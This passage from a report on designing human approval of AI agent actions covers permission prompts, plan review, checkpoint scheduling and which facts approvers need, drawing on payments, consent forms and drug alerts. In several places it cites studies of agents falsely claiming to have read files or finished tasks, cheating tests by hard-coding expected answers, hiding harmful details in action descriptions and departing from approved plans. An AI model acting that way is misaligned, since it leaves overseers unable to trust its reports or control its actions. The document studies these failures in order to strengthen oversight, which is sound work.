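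The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, so the study is more useful for suggesting which designs to test than for choosing between them. The researchers also assumed that every statement of the combined effect was true. In a separate test without people, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When some of the records were missing, the share of cumulative violations it caught fell from 86% to 64%. It is still unknown whether people would notice a statement that was confident but wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say that testing this is the necessary next experiment.

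### Who should write the description

Having the agent describe its own actions takes the least extra work, since it already has the request, the command and some reason for connecting the two. But the approver is there to check the agent. How far to trust the agent's descriptions depends on whether it is describing an action, a reason or a result.

Agents can state very reliably what they are about to do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down each decision before making it. The move differed from the written decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. The stated reasons were less reliable. In about a third of the mistakes by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Wang could classify, the model stated a rule and plausible numbers and then chose a move that the rule excluded. Poker also makes actions easy to describe, because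 "raise" names both the command and its immediate effect, so we can't infer from this result whether an agent can foresee what a database query will do.

Agents are much less reliable about what they have already done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. A file counted as read if the agent had read one distinctive line of it, yet the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Its report was misleading in four in five of these incomplete runs. In just over half of them, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have read everything, and in about a quarter it didn't mention the unread files.

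Reports from real work contain fewer false statements, but still many. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of what the agents had done and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69% of those overstated success. The overstatements were often based on something true. One agent made the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the user was waiting on.

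These are all reports after the fact, so they don't give an error rate for permission prompts. But prompts often depend on the agent's earlier work. When an agent requests approval to "Send the auditor the totals I prepared", it is also describing, perhaps wrongly, how it made the file. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which an agent had to email the staff handbook to a new employee. The message said the handbook was attached, but the tool call contained no attachment. Someone who read only the message would have approved it, but a line reading "Attachments: none" would have revealed the mistake.

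Most agents that misdescribe their work are probably not hiding anything. Among the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the agent's reaction to a harmful action is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Even an honest agent can't warn an approver about damage it hasn't noticed.

The agent's explanation is still worth keeping. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. Before each command, the agent had to declare what kind of act it was, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and give a reason. Software then compared the declared kind with the recorded effects. The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44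 of those, they disclosed the cheating in their reasons, for instance by writing that they would replace a formula with a list of expected answers. The recorded effects contradicted the declaration in only three runs, and the agents' reasons had already disclosed the cheating in all three.

The comparison is a little unfair to the automatic check. Agents mostly cheated by editing files directly, and the software didn't ask them to declare what kind of act an edit was, so the check had no declaration to compare with the edit. The people who looked for disclosures also had an easier job than an approver would, since they knew which runs involved cheating and examined the steps that carried it out. Even so, an approver could learn something from a reason like "hard-code the expected answers to pass the tests" that a list of changed files might not show.

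Software that reads the recorded call has no such insight, but it also doesn't leave out a recipient just because the agent did. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the bad requests when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given a card that software had filled in from the call itself. All 15 improved. In many of the bad cases, the agent's description omitted the harmful detail, so no approver could have caught it from the description. The 30% therefore reflects descriptions from a compromised agent, and is little evidence of how approvers would do with ordinary ones.

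The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of those refusals were about dummy text that stood in for real message bodies, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the study, like Caper's, is evidence only about what a description must contain. Adding the agent's explanation to the card made almost no difference to the models' decisions, which is mildly reassuring for designers who want to show both.

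An approval is a safeguard only if the action that runs is the one that was shown, regardless of who wrote the description. Some payment rules already apply this principle by tying an approval to one amount and payee. The action that runs can differ from the one shown even when no attacker is involved. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text.

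Software that describes an action's effects can report only what someone has programmed it to recognise. It can count 1,550 deleted records without detecting that 1,310 of them represent patients who expect to be seen. A second model could make that connection, if it works from the records and not from the agent's account. Yang and colleagues built a checker that does this for finished reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers gave it the same records and just asked whether anything in the report was unfaithful. A second model therefore needs instructions on what kinds of mismatch to look for.

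Identifying the decisions a user should check is harder. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In its method, ordinary software first groups the evidence and links each piece to its source, and then a model judges which decisions matter. With this method, the share of sessions in which the model cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 51% to 56%, averaged over the eight models, so it still cited none in 44% of sessions.

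In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find places where a program no longer matched its documentation. The organised evidence raised its score for locating the altered code from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. A second model can find the right line and still describe it badly, which is a good reason to show the approver the line as well as the description.

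Judging effects seems to work better when the approver is independent of the agent, though the evidence is indirect. *Shall We Approve?* also tested letting the agent itself see a summary of its file changes after each command and undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when a separate approver judged the effects before they became permanent. But the separate approver was also a different model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its independence.

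A sensible division of the work would be for software to supply the facts, a second model to condense them if they are too long, and the agent to supply its reason under a label that marks it as the agent's own claim. For the hospital query, the prompt might then read:

- Recorded effect: deletes 1,550 appointments, 1,310 of them created since 9 March.
- Agent's stated reason: remove duplicate test appointments.

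A manager who remembers that the clinics began booking real patients on 9 March will see at once that the two lines conflict. But software wouldn't normally split the records at that date, because the query doesn't mention it. Someone who knows the clinics, or a second model that has read their records, would have to identify the date as important.

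## Judging a whole plan

An approver who judges a whole plan decides on many actions at once, usually before the agent has chosen the exact arguments for any of them. The plan shows where the work is heading, which a prompt to approve a single action rarely does, but it doesn't yet include the kind of detail that made the hospital query dangerous.

### The 39% rejection rate

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, because most users can tell whether a plan describes the work they wanted, and far fewer can judge the safety of a shell command.

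Plans probably also come less often. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, whereas someone who saw three plans a day would have little chance to get used to them. Anthropic doesn't report how many plans people see, how long the plans are or how long people spend on them, so we can't tell how much of the gap exists because plans are rarer.

A user who wants one detail changed has to send the plan back or rewrite it by hand, so many rejections may be requests for another draft rather than signs that the user spotted a danger. If every task ends with an approved plan, 61 approvals out of 100 plans shown means 61 tasks and 39 returned drafts. Those drafts could come from 39 tasks with one revision each, or from 13 tasks with three each.

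The 39% also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. A user who refuses a permission prompt stops that call, but a user who rejects a plan just gets another draft. Suppose one step of a plan will email customer data to the wrong company, and the user rejects the plan because they want a different file format. The email step will probably still be in the next draft, which the user approves because the format is now right. To measure how often people catch such steps, a researcher could plant one in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands, and count the people who object to that step.

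### What people do with plans

Interviews with developers support the idea that people mostly use plans to steer the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers said they drafted plans with the agent to reduce later review and repair. They told the agent which of several approaches to take, asked it why it had proposed two classes instead of one, and broke the job into pieces small enough to test. When a description in words wasn't enough, one developer wrote the crucial code and put it in the plan.

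The developers found it hard to know how much to specify, because too little detail leaves the agent to guess, and with too much they might as well write the code themselves. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that route, but the developer wanted a program that also lets the user set the length of the stop.

In at least five interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also used the plan as evidence of what the agent had done. One developer ignored everything in between and said, "I just look at the plan". Most of the 17 developers rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they had already cut the tasks into small pieces. The sample is too small and too expert to show how common the habit is, but other evidence suggests that close reading during a run is unusual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues,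 30.8% of practitioners said they review changes step by step, and several interviewees skipped or gave up on the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it.

People look harder at a plan when fixing it is their job, at least at first. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a research lab to repair plans that divided a question among several specialised agents. One task was to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. The screen showed each plan as a diagram of linked steps. Ten people inspected the plan step by step before running it, and three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. In 169 of their 178 typed comments, participants told the planner what to change, and in only nine did they describe a fault. They often checked intermediate results in the first half of a session, but as they tired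 they began to accept answers that merely looked plausible.

Better editing tools didn't improve participants' accuracy. In one version of the system, participants could have a model rewrite a selected part of the plan, or merge and split steps. They found this less mentally demanding, but reached the right answer in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 71.2% in the simpler version. With 13 people, the difference could be due to chance. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that the harder job is checking that the edited plan still fits together.

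### Plausible plans that are wrong

The largest experiment on plan review suggests that people have trouble telling a good plan from a flawed one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action.

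The experiment varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could intervene as the agent carried it out, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Those who could intervene could check each action before it ran, then let it proceed, give feedback or replace it. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

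The agent's original plans were flawed in three of the six tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one main step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the actions the agent could take.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (no involvement) | Correct result: no involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
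|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

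The group with no involvement trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so a plan's quality made almost no difference to whether they trusted it. Editing the plans didn't help people judge them. All four groups judged plans correctly about half the time, trusting sound ones and distrusting flawed ones, which is roughly what they would have scored by trusting every plan. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He, Demartini and Gadiraju blame the plans' clear, logical layout, which made them look right at first glance. Step-by-step traces can mislead in a similar way, since participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors in them.

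The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. The researchers asked whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome, but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed even though it gave the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest failure, because 89% of that group trusted it and it never gave them the right result.

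People who could edit the plans sometimes made them worse. Involvement in planning helped a few currency exchanges succeed but significantly reduced success on the alarm task, where the original plan had been fine. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step to be split. Checking the actions helped most on the trip task, where people could correct a bad choice as the agent made it. Averaged over the six tasks, no kind of involvement reliably changed the share of correct results. Both kinds made the work more demanding and left people less confident in the stage they had been involved in.

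Reviewing plans could still be worthwhile, because plans with the two lowest quality grades led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for plans with the top grade. But the approver has to recognise a plan's flaw and fix it without breaking something else.

### A sound step with a wrong argument

Even with a top-grade plan, 235 of 717 tasks in the experiment ended wrong. In about 115 of these, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong argument. In about 114 others, it failed to produce a valid action, and in six it chose the wrong action.

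The trip to Japan accounts for at least 108 of the 235 failures. Its plan included a step for the user to choose between several routes. When the agent ran without supervision, it chose the first route itself, and that route didn't match the request. Current models would surely make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the person who approved the plan is no better able to notice one when it happens.

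In an invented example, an accounting firm has 9,000 clients. In December 2026, a manager asks an agent to tidy the client list, and approves this plan:

1. Find clients who have been inactive for seven years.
2. Archive their old records.
3. Check that the archive opens.
4. Report how many clients were archived.

The plan is exactly what the manager wants. The agent could carry out the second step with either of these calls:

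| Tool call | Clients archived | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| `archive_clients(last_active_before="2019-12-01")` | 2,100 | 0 |
| `archive_clients(created_before="2019-12-01")` | 5,400 | 3,300 |

The second call archives every client who joined the firm more than seven years ago, including its most loyal customers. Even a careful reader could not see this from the plan, because the plan is the same in both cases. The fourth step would report 5,400 clients, but only after they had been archived.

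A plan can't always include every argument, because many arguments don't exist yet when the approver reads it. An agent booking a flight, for example, can't give the flight number until it has searched for flights. But the plan can set limits, such as "about 2,100 clients, none of them active since December 2019". Software can then check the actual call against both limits and, if it breaks either one, stop the agent before it archives any clients.

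The risk also grows with the number of actions that one approval covers. If each of 20 actions has an independent 2% chance of a wrong argument, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

### Harmless commands in an unwanted plan

The opposite failure occurs when every action is acceptable and the plan they add up to is not. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find a meeting room big enough for the team. The agent decides to estimate how many people will turn up, and asks permission to:

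- read the team's calendars
- read the log of the office's entry doors
- count the days on which each person came in
- save the counts in a spreadsheet
- share the spreadsheet with the manager.

The manager is allowed to see all this data, nothing leaves the company and the agent deletes nothing, so each prompt looks fine on its own. Together, the five actions produce a record of how often each employee comes to the office. The manager never wanted one, and the staff might be upset to learn that it exists.

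Software would have trouble catching this because the agent breaks no rule. In the invoice case, a monitor could compare the file with the user's instruction that the auditor should get only totals. But a manager who saw "work out how often each person comes to the office" in a plan could reply that the team has twelve members and needs twelve chairs. The wording matters even at this level, because a plan that said only "estimate attendance" would probably be approved.

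### How far agents depart from their plans

An approved plan protects the user only as far as the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more software problems. Reminding it of the plan at intervals reduced violations and could improve success. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, so approving a weak plan can do harm.

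The agent was given those plans as instructions, and it might treat a plan of its own differently. The evidence on standing instructions, the files in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project, has a similar limitation. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against the changes agents made in public projects and found an average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never, so the average doesn't describe a typical instruction. If agents treat approved plans the same way, they will reliably follow some kinds of step and repeatedly fail to follow others, and a developer could learn which are which.

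Agents can also depart from a plan without their own account showing it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. In one travel task, the list recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th, so a user who compared the list with the plan would have found nothing wrong.

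Long runs cause further problems. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described agents that make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one in another part of the project. Another said that after half an hour to an hour, the agent starts doing things nobody asked for.

### Where to check during a task

If the approver reads the plan at the start and the result at the end, an error in the middle can spoil everything after it. Seven of the eight people Zhou and colleagues observed disliked checking only at the end. They also didn't want to check everything, and one said it would be easier to do the task alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model to work out where pausing would save the most time.

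Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *c* be the time needed for a check, *d* the time to inspect one step when looking for an error, and *r* the time the agent needs to redo a step. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P(no error) · T\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · [(*m* − *i*)*d* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + T\*(*m* − 1)]

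where the sum runs over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and T\*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* onwards. The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* that gives the lowest total. Checking too often adds up the *c* terms, while checking too rarely means long searches and a lot of work to redo. (The full model also lets the times vary from step to step.)

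One of their examples has five steps, and the agent gets the first two right only 70% of the time. After the user confirms step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2 and 3. The next check is at the end, because the last two steps are more reliable.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was:

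| Position of the error | Effect of checks during the task |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less time |
| Middle | About 2% less time |
| Late | 4.5% more time |

How often people said they wanted to check the agent's work depended more on the task's importance than on the agent's reliability. One participant wanted frequent checks for an elaborate task like planning a trip, but only a final check for buying groceries. Yet the shopping agent got each step right only 87.5% of the time, so it had a 34% chance of completing eight steps without a mistake.

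Six of the seven runs that each participant supervised contained an error, so participants had more errors to catch than they would with a good modern agent. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would finish the eight steps without a mistake 92% of the time, so most checks would find no errors.

The model also counts only time, and its checks come after the steps they cover. A later check is enough for a wrong item in a shopping basket, which the agent can replace, but the approver has to see actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting something permanently, before they run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

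### When a plan approval should lapse

An approval should lapse when the agent is about to do something that the approver didn't agree to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan first, then asking again if the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes letting routine work continue uninterrupted within limits declared in advance, and adds that unusual behaviour or mounting costs may also be reasons to involve a person.

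Four kinds of change seem serious enough to end an approval. In the accounting firm, they might look like this:

| Change | What the manager approved | What the agent now proposes |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | Send the final count to the manager | Also send the client list to a storage company |
| Wider scope | Archive about 2,100 clients | Archive 5,400 clients |
| Irreversible step | Move the records to the archive | Delete the originals to free up space |
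| Changed assumption | Inactive clients have no open cases | 40 of them have an open tax dispute |

Software can apply most of this as a rule. Let *R* be the approved recipients, *S* the approved set of records and *I* the irreversible actions that the plan names. The approval covers a new action *a* only if

recipients(*a*) ⊆ *R*, records(*a*) ⊆ *S*, and *a* is either reversible or in *I*.

Assumptions are harder to check because someone has to write them down first. The manager may never have thought about tax disputes. A review process designed by Sun and colleagues partly addresses this. Before following a plan, the agent looks for unresolved choices with important consequences, and it asks the user about them before doing any work that depends on the answers. The process also includes a review of material changes to the plan, but only at the end of the agent's response, which would be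 too late if the change was to delete the originals.

If approvals lapse too easily, users will again spend all day answering prompts. The agent shouldn't need new approval to retry a failed download or to reorder steps that only read data. A limit such as "about 2,100" clients also needs some tolerance, so that the agent can archive 2,140 without asking.

When an approval lapses, the approver should see what has changed since the version they approved. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review all the code again after every correction, since the agent may have altered other parts. Plans have the same problem. If a 15-line plan is revised four times and each revision changes two lines, someone who rereads the whole plan each time reads 75 lines in total, while someone who reads only the changes after the first version reads 23.

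A list of changes also exposes edits that nobody requested. He, Kim and colleagues tested models on 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction for repairing it. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left between 97% and 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the kind of repair. The few changed steps would be easy to miss in a full reading. When the model was asked for a list of edits instead, all the other steps stayed the same, but on maths problems the repaired plans gave the right answer only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for full rewriting. A product can keep the accuracy of full rewriting and still show a list of changes if the model rewrites the plan and ordinary software compares the two versions. One participant in the user study asked for such a visual comparison, though the researchers didn't test whether it would improve decisions.

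The comparison has to cover effects as well as wording. "Archive their old records" reads the same whether the agent archives 2,100 clients or 5,400, so comparing the text would show no change. A useful prompt would show "Approved: about 2,100 inactive clients. Now: 5,400 clients, 3,300 of them active." It should also keep showing the original figure after later approvals. Otherwise the agent could go from 2,100 to 2,400 and then to 2,700, and each increase would look small.

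Showing people only the changes to a plan doesn't help them catch a flaw they have already approved. Someone who had accepted the flawed currency plan would see no changes and have no reason to look at it again.

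## Facts that must stay in view: payments, medicine and infrastructure

A manager who approved archiving about 2,100 clients needs to keep seeing that figure when the agent proposes a larger one. Most actions have a few essential facts like this, which an approver should see without clicking. A fact is essential if a plausible change in it would change the decision.

Suppose a letting agency manages 400 flats, and a manager asks an AI agent to tell the tenants of one building, Mill Court, that their rent will rise by 3% in March. The AI agent prepares an email with a letter attached.

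| Detail | Proposed | Plausible mistake | Would the manager still approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 62 tenants of Mill Court | All 400 tenants | No |
| Rent increase | 3% | 30% | No |
| Start date | 1 March | 1 January | No |
| Sender | The lettings office | The manager's own address | Probably |
| Format of the letter | PDF | Word | Yes |

The recipients, the increase and the start date are essential even when they are correct, because the manager can't rule out a 30% rise without seeing the figure.

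Considering only plausible errors keeps the list short. The prompt needn't rule out errors the agent is very unlikely to make, such as writing to the tenants in Latin. Designers should judge plausibility from records of what agents get wrong, because they won't think of every error themselves. Few would have thought to list whether an email has an attachment before an agent announced a staff handbook that it hadn't attached.

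The cases described so far suggest six candidates:

| Fact | A change that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| Target | The test database becomes the live one |
| Recipient | The auditor becomes a stranger |
| Amount or number of records | 240 appointments become 1,550 |
| Reversibility | Moving records to an archive becomes deleting them |
| New privileges | Read-only access to billing becomes control of the whole account |
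| Departure from the request | A ride the user needs becomes insurance nobody asked for |

Software can read a recipient directly from the tool call, but it must compare the call with what the user said to tell whether it departs from the request.

### When everything seems essential

For some actions, the test produces a long list. A prescription has a patient, a drug, a dose, a route into the body, a frequency and a duration, and a mistake in any of them can do serious harm. Methotrexate, for example, is taken weekly for arthritis, and the same dose taken daily can kill. All six facts should stay in view, even if that makes the prompt longer.

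In a firewall with 200 rules, a change to almost any rule could expose a server, but nobody will read 200 lines carefully at a permission prompt. It helps to describe the effect of the change instead. "Makes the customer database reachable from the internet" covers many possible rules in one line.

Software can also check details that have a known right value. If a company has a standard 40-clause contract and a draft changes two clauses, the prompt can show only those two. This works only if the comparison is reliable. If a dozen or more essential facts still remain, the action is probably too big for a prompt, and the agent should split it up or someone should review it properly.

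Adding less important details "to be safe" can make approvers miss errors in the important ones. Suppose a prompt lists 20 details. Five each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the other 15 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A hurried approver who checks five details at random will catch a quarter of the errors on average. If the prompt shows only the five riskier details, the approver can check them all and will catch 97% of the errors on average.

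Which facts must stay in view also depends on who is reading them. If the approver can't interpret a detail, the designer has to explain it in terms the approver understands or send the decision to someone else. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends giving employees a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to a person with different authority.

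### Payments: the amount and the payee

EU law specifies the essential facts for approving an online payment. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* sets out how banks and other payment companies must confirm that a payment comes from the right person. When someone pays remotely, the bank must make them aware of the amount and the payee. Their approval generates an authentication code specific to both. The bank must check that the code it accepts matches the original amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates the code.

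If a customer approves €480 to a plumber and malicious software then replaces the plumber's account with a thief's, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The software might instead alter the screen, so the customer sees the plumber's name while approving a payment to the thief. The rule covers this too, because banks must protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display.

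Even in a tightly regulated field, an approval that covers more than one action can leave out an important fact. When one approval covers a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the named payees, but read literally, this rule doesn't fix how much each payee gets. If someone approves €9,000 for a builder and €1,000 for a cleaner, the total and the names would stay the same if the two amounts were swapped.

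The amount and the payee are enough for a single payment because a payment instruction can only move money to someone. Once those two facts are fixed, little else in the instruction can go wrong. The payer has also usually started the payment, so they know what it is for.

The amount and the payee's name don't show whether the payment is a good idea. A person paying a fake invoice may see the correct amount and the swindler's real account name, and approve both. They may also approve a bill they have already paid. These gaps matter more when an agent starts the payment, because the approver may not know the reason for it. Yan's participants often approved the unrequested travel insurance, and checking the amount would not have helped them because it was correct.

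Purchases also involve details beyond the payment, such as the delivery address. In a hypothetical example from Tsipursky, an employee approves an order for machinery after seeing the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes both the quantity and the delivery address. A code tied to the amount and payee would become invalid if the larger order cost more. But if only the address changed, the code would stay valid and the machinery would go to the wrong place.

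Tsipursky proposes showing approvers the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the affected records, the money or data at stake, and the consequences. The approval would lapse after a set time or a material change. The list comes from an opinion article and is not a tested design, but it overlaps heavily with the six candidates above.

Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, applies the European payment rule to agents. The screen should take its critical details from the same structured description that the software will enforce when it carries out the action. The agent may explain its recommendation, but any change it makes to the destination or permissions should trigger a new decision. Gervais suggests a useful test for product teams, in which they approve a file transfer, change the recipient, the file or the permissions before it runs, and check whether the system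 refuses.

Tying an approval to the right facts doesn't make people check them. Gervais points out that the US standards agency NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may skip even such a short check.

### Research consent: key information first

Decisions about joining medical research are less uniform than decisions about paying a bill. The US rule on consent, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2019), therefore sets a standard for choosing facts instead of a short, fixed list. Researchers must give volunteers the information that a reasonable person would want. The consent form must begin by concisely presenting the key information most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part.

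This is close to the test for essential facts, since both depend on what could change the person's mind. The rest of the form must also help readers understand those reasons and not "merely provide lists of isolated facts". A permission prompt that prints every argument of a tool call would fail that requirement.

Mozersky, Wroblewski and colleagues (2020) observe in *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* that the regulations don't specify what counts as key information. When the government published the rule, it suggested five items, which Wayne State University's *Consent Guidance Key Information* (2019) lists: that the project is research and that participation is voluntary, what it involves, its most important risks, its expected benefits, and the alternatives. Even with this list, somebody has to decide which risks are most important.

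Several trials have measured the effects of shortening consent forms. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave each of 334 people one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention study. The participants imagined they were patients considering the study, then answered questions without being able to look back at the form.

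| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score on 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form did best, but length may not be the reason it beat the long one. Emanuel and colleagues had also rewritten it in simpler words and put the risks in tables. Comparing the medium and short forms is a better test of length, because both used plain language and tables. Cutting the form from 14 pages to three lowered the average score by ten percentage points, so the short form seems to have left out something useful.

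Despite that loss, readers of the short form were just as likely as readers of the medium form to say they were well informed. People are poor judges of what a summary has left out, so testing approval prompts by asking people whether they had enough information can mislead.

In an earlier trial, real patients understood a short consent form about as well as a long one. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested forms of 1,821 and 5,927 words at 154 sites in an international HIV study. Of the 4,229 people who completed the survey, about four in five in each group understood that chance would decide when they started treatment. Satisfaction was also about the same in both groups.

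The real setting makes this result more relevant to actual consent, but the effect of the form is harder to isolate. Staff explained the study in person, which usually took an hour or more at almost half the sites, and a good explanation could make up for a bad form. An approver at a permission prompt has nobody to explain the action, except perhaps the agent.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* gave more support to shorter forms. In a genetic study, the short form compared well with the standard one on almost every measure, including how much participants remembered.

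Together, the trials suggest that researchers can cut a lot of text from a form without harming understanding, but can also cut too much. We can't use them to decide how many lines a permission prompt should have, because even the three-page form takes about six minutes to read. The choice of key facts is all the more important because many people read nothing else. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants routinely ignored the full form once a short summary was attached.

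### Drug alerts: too many warnings

Prescribing software is an example of designers treating too many facts as essential. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's records and a database of known problems. It may display an alert about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90%, even after some hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

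An override isn't necessarily a mistake, however. The doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had experts judge whether the overrides were justified. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows why this matters:

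| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | About 62 |
| Dose for patients with poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | About 686 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | About 530 |

The last column follows from the other two if the overrides the experts judged were typical. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were sensible and most of the kidney overrides weren't. Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, the override rate doesn't show how well people are deciding.

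The allergy alerts mostly fail the test for essential facts. Each may be accurate, but if doctors are right to override 71 in every 100, an alert usually gives them no reason to change the order. The software should probably show fewer of them. The kidney alerts pass the test because they often should have changed the decision, but doctors overrode them. Poly and colleagues suggest concentrating on the important alerts and explaining why each one appeared.

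Useless alerts may also make people ignore useful ones. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an alert with each additional one during a patient's visit. But patients who trigger many alerts may have complicated illnesses for which the standard advice is often wrong, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

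These override rates don't transfer directly to approving an agent's work. A doctor who overrides an alert has already chosen the drug and the dose. If an agent drafts the prescription, the doctor may be the first person to think about the dose, so the screen has to draw attention to the prescription itself before it adds any warnings.

### Infrastructure: a long list of changes

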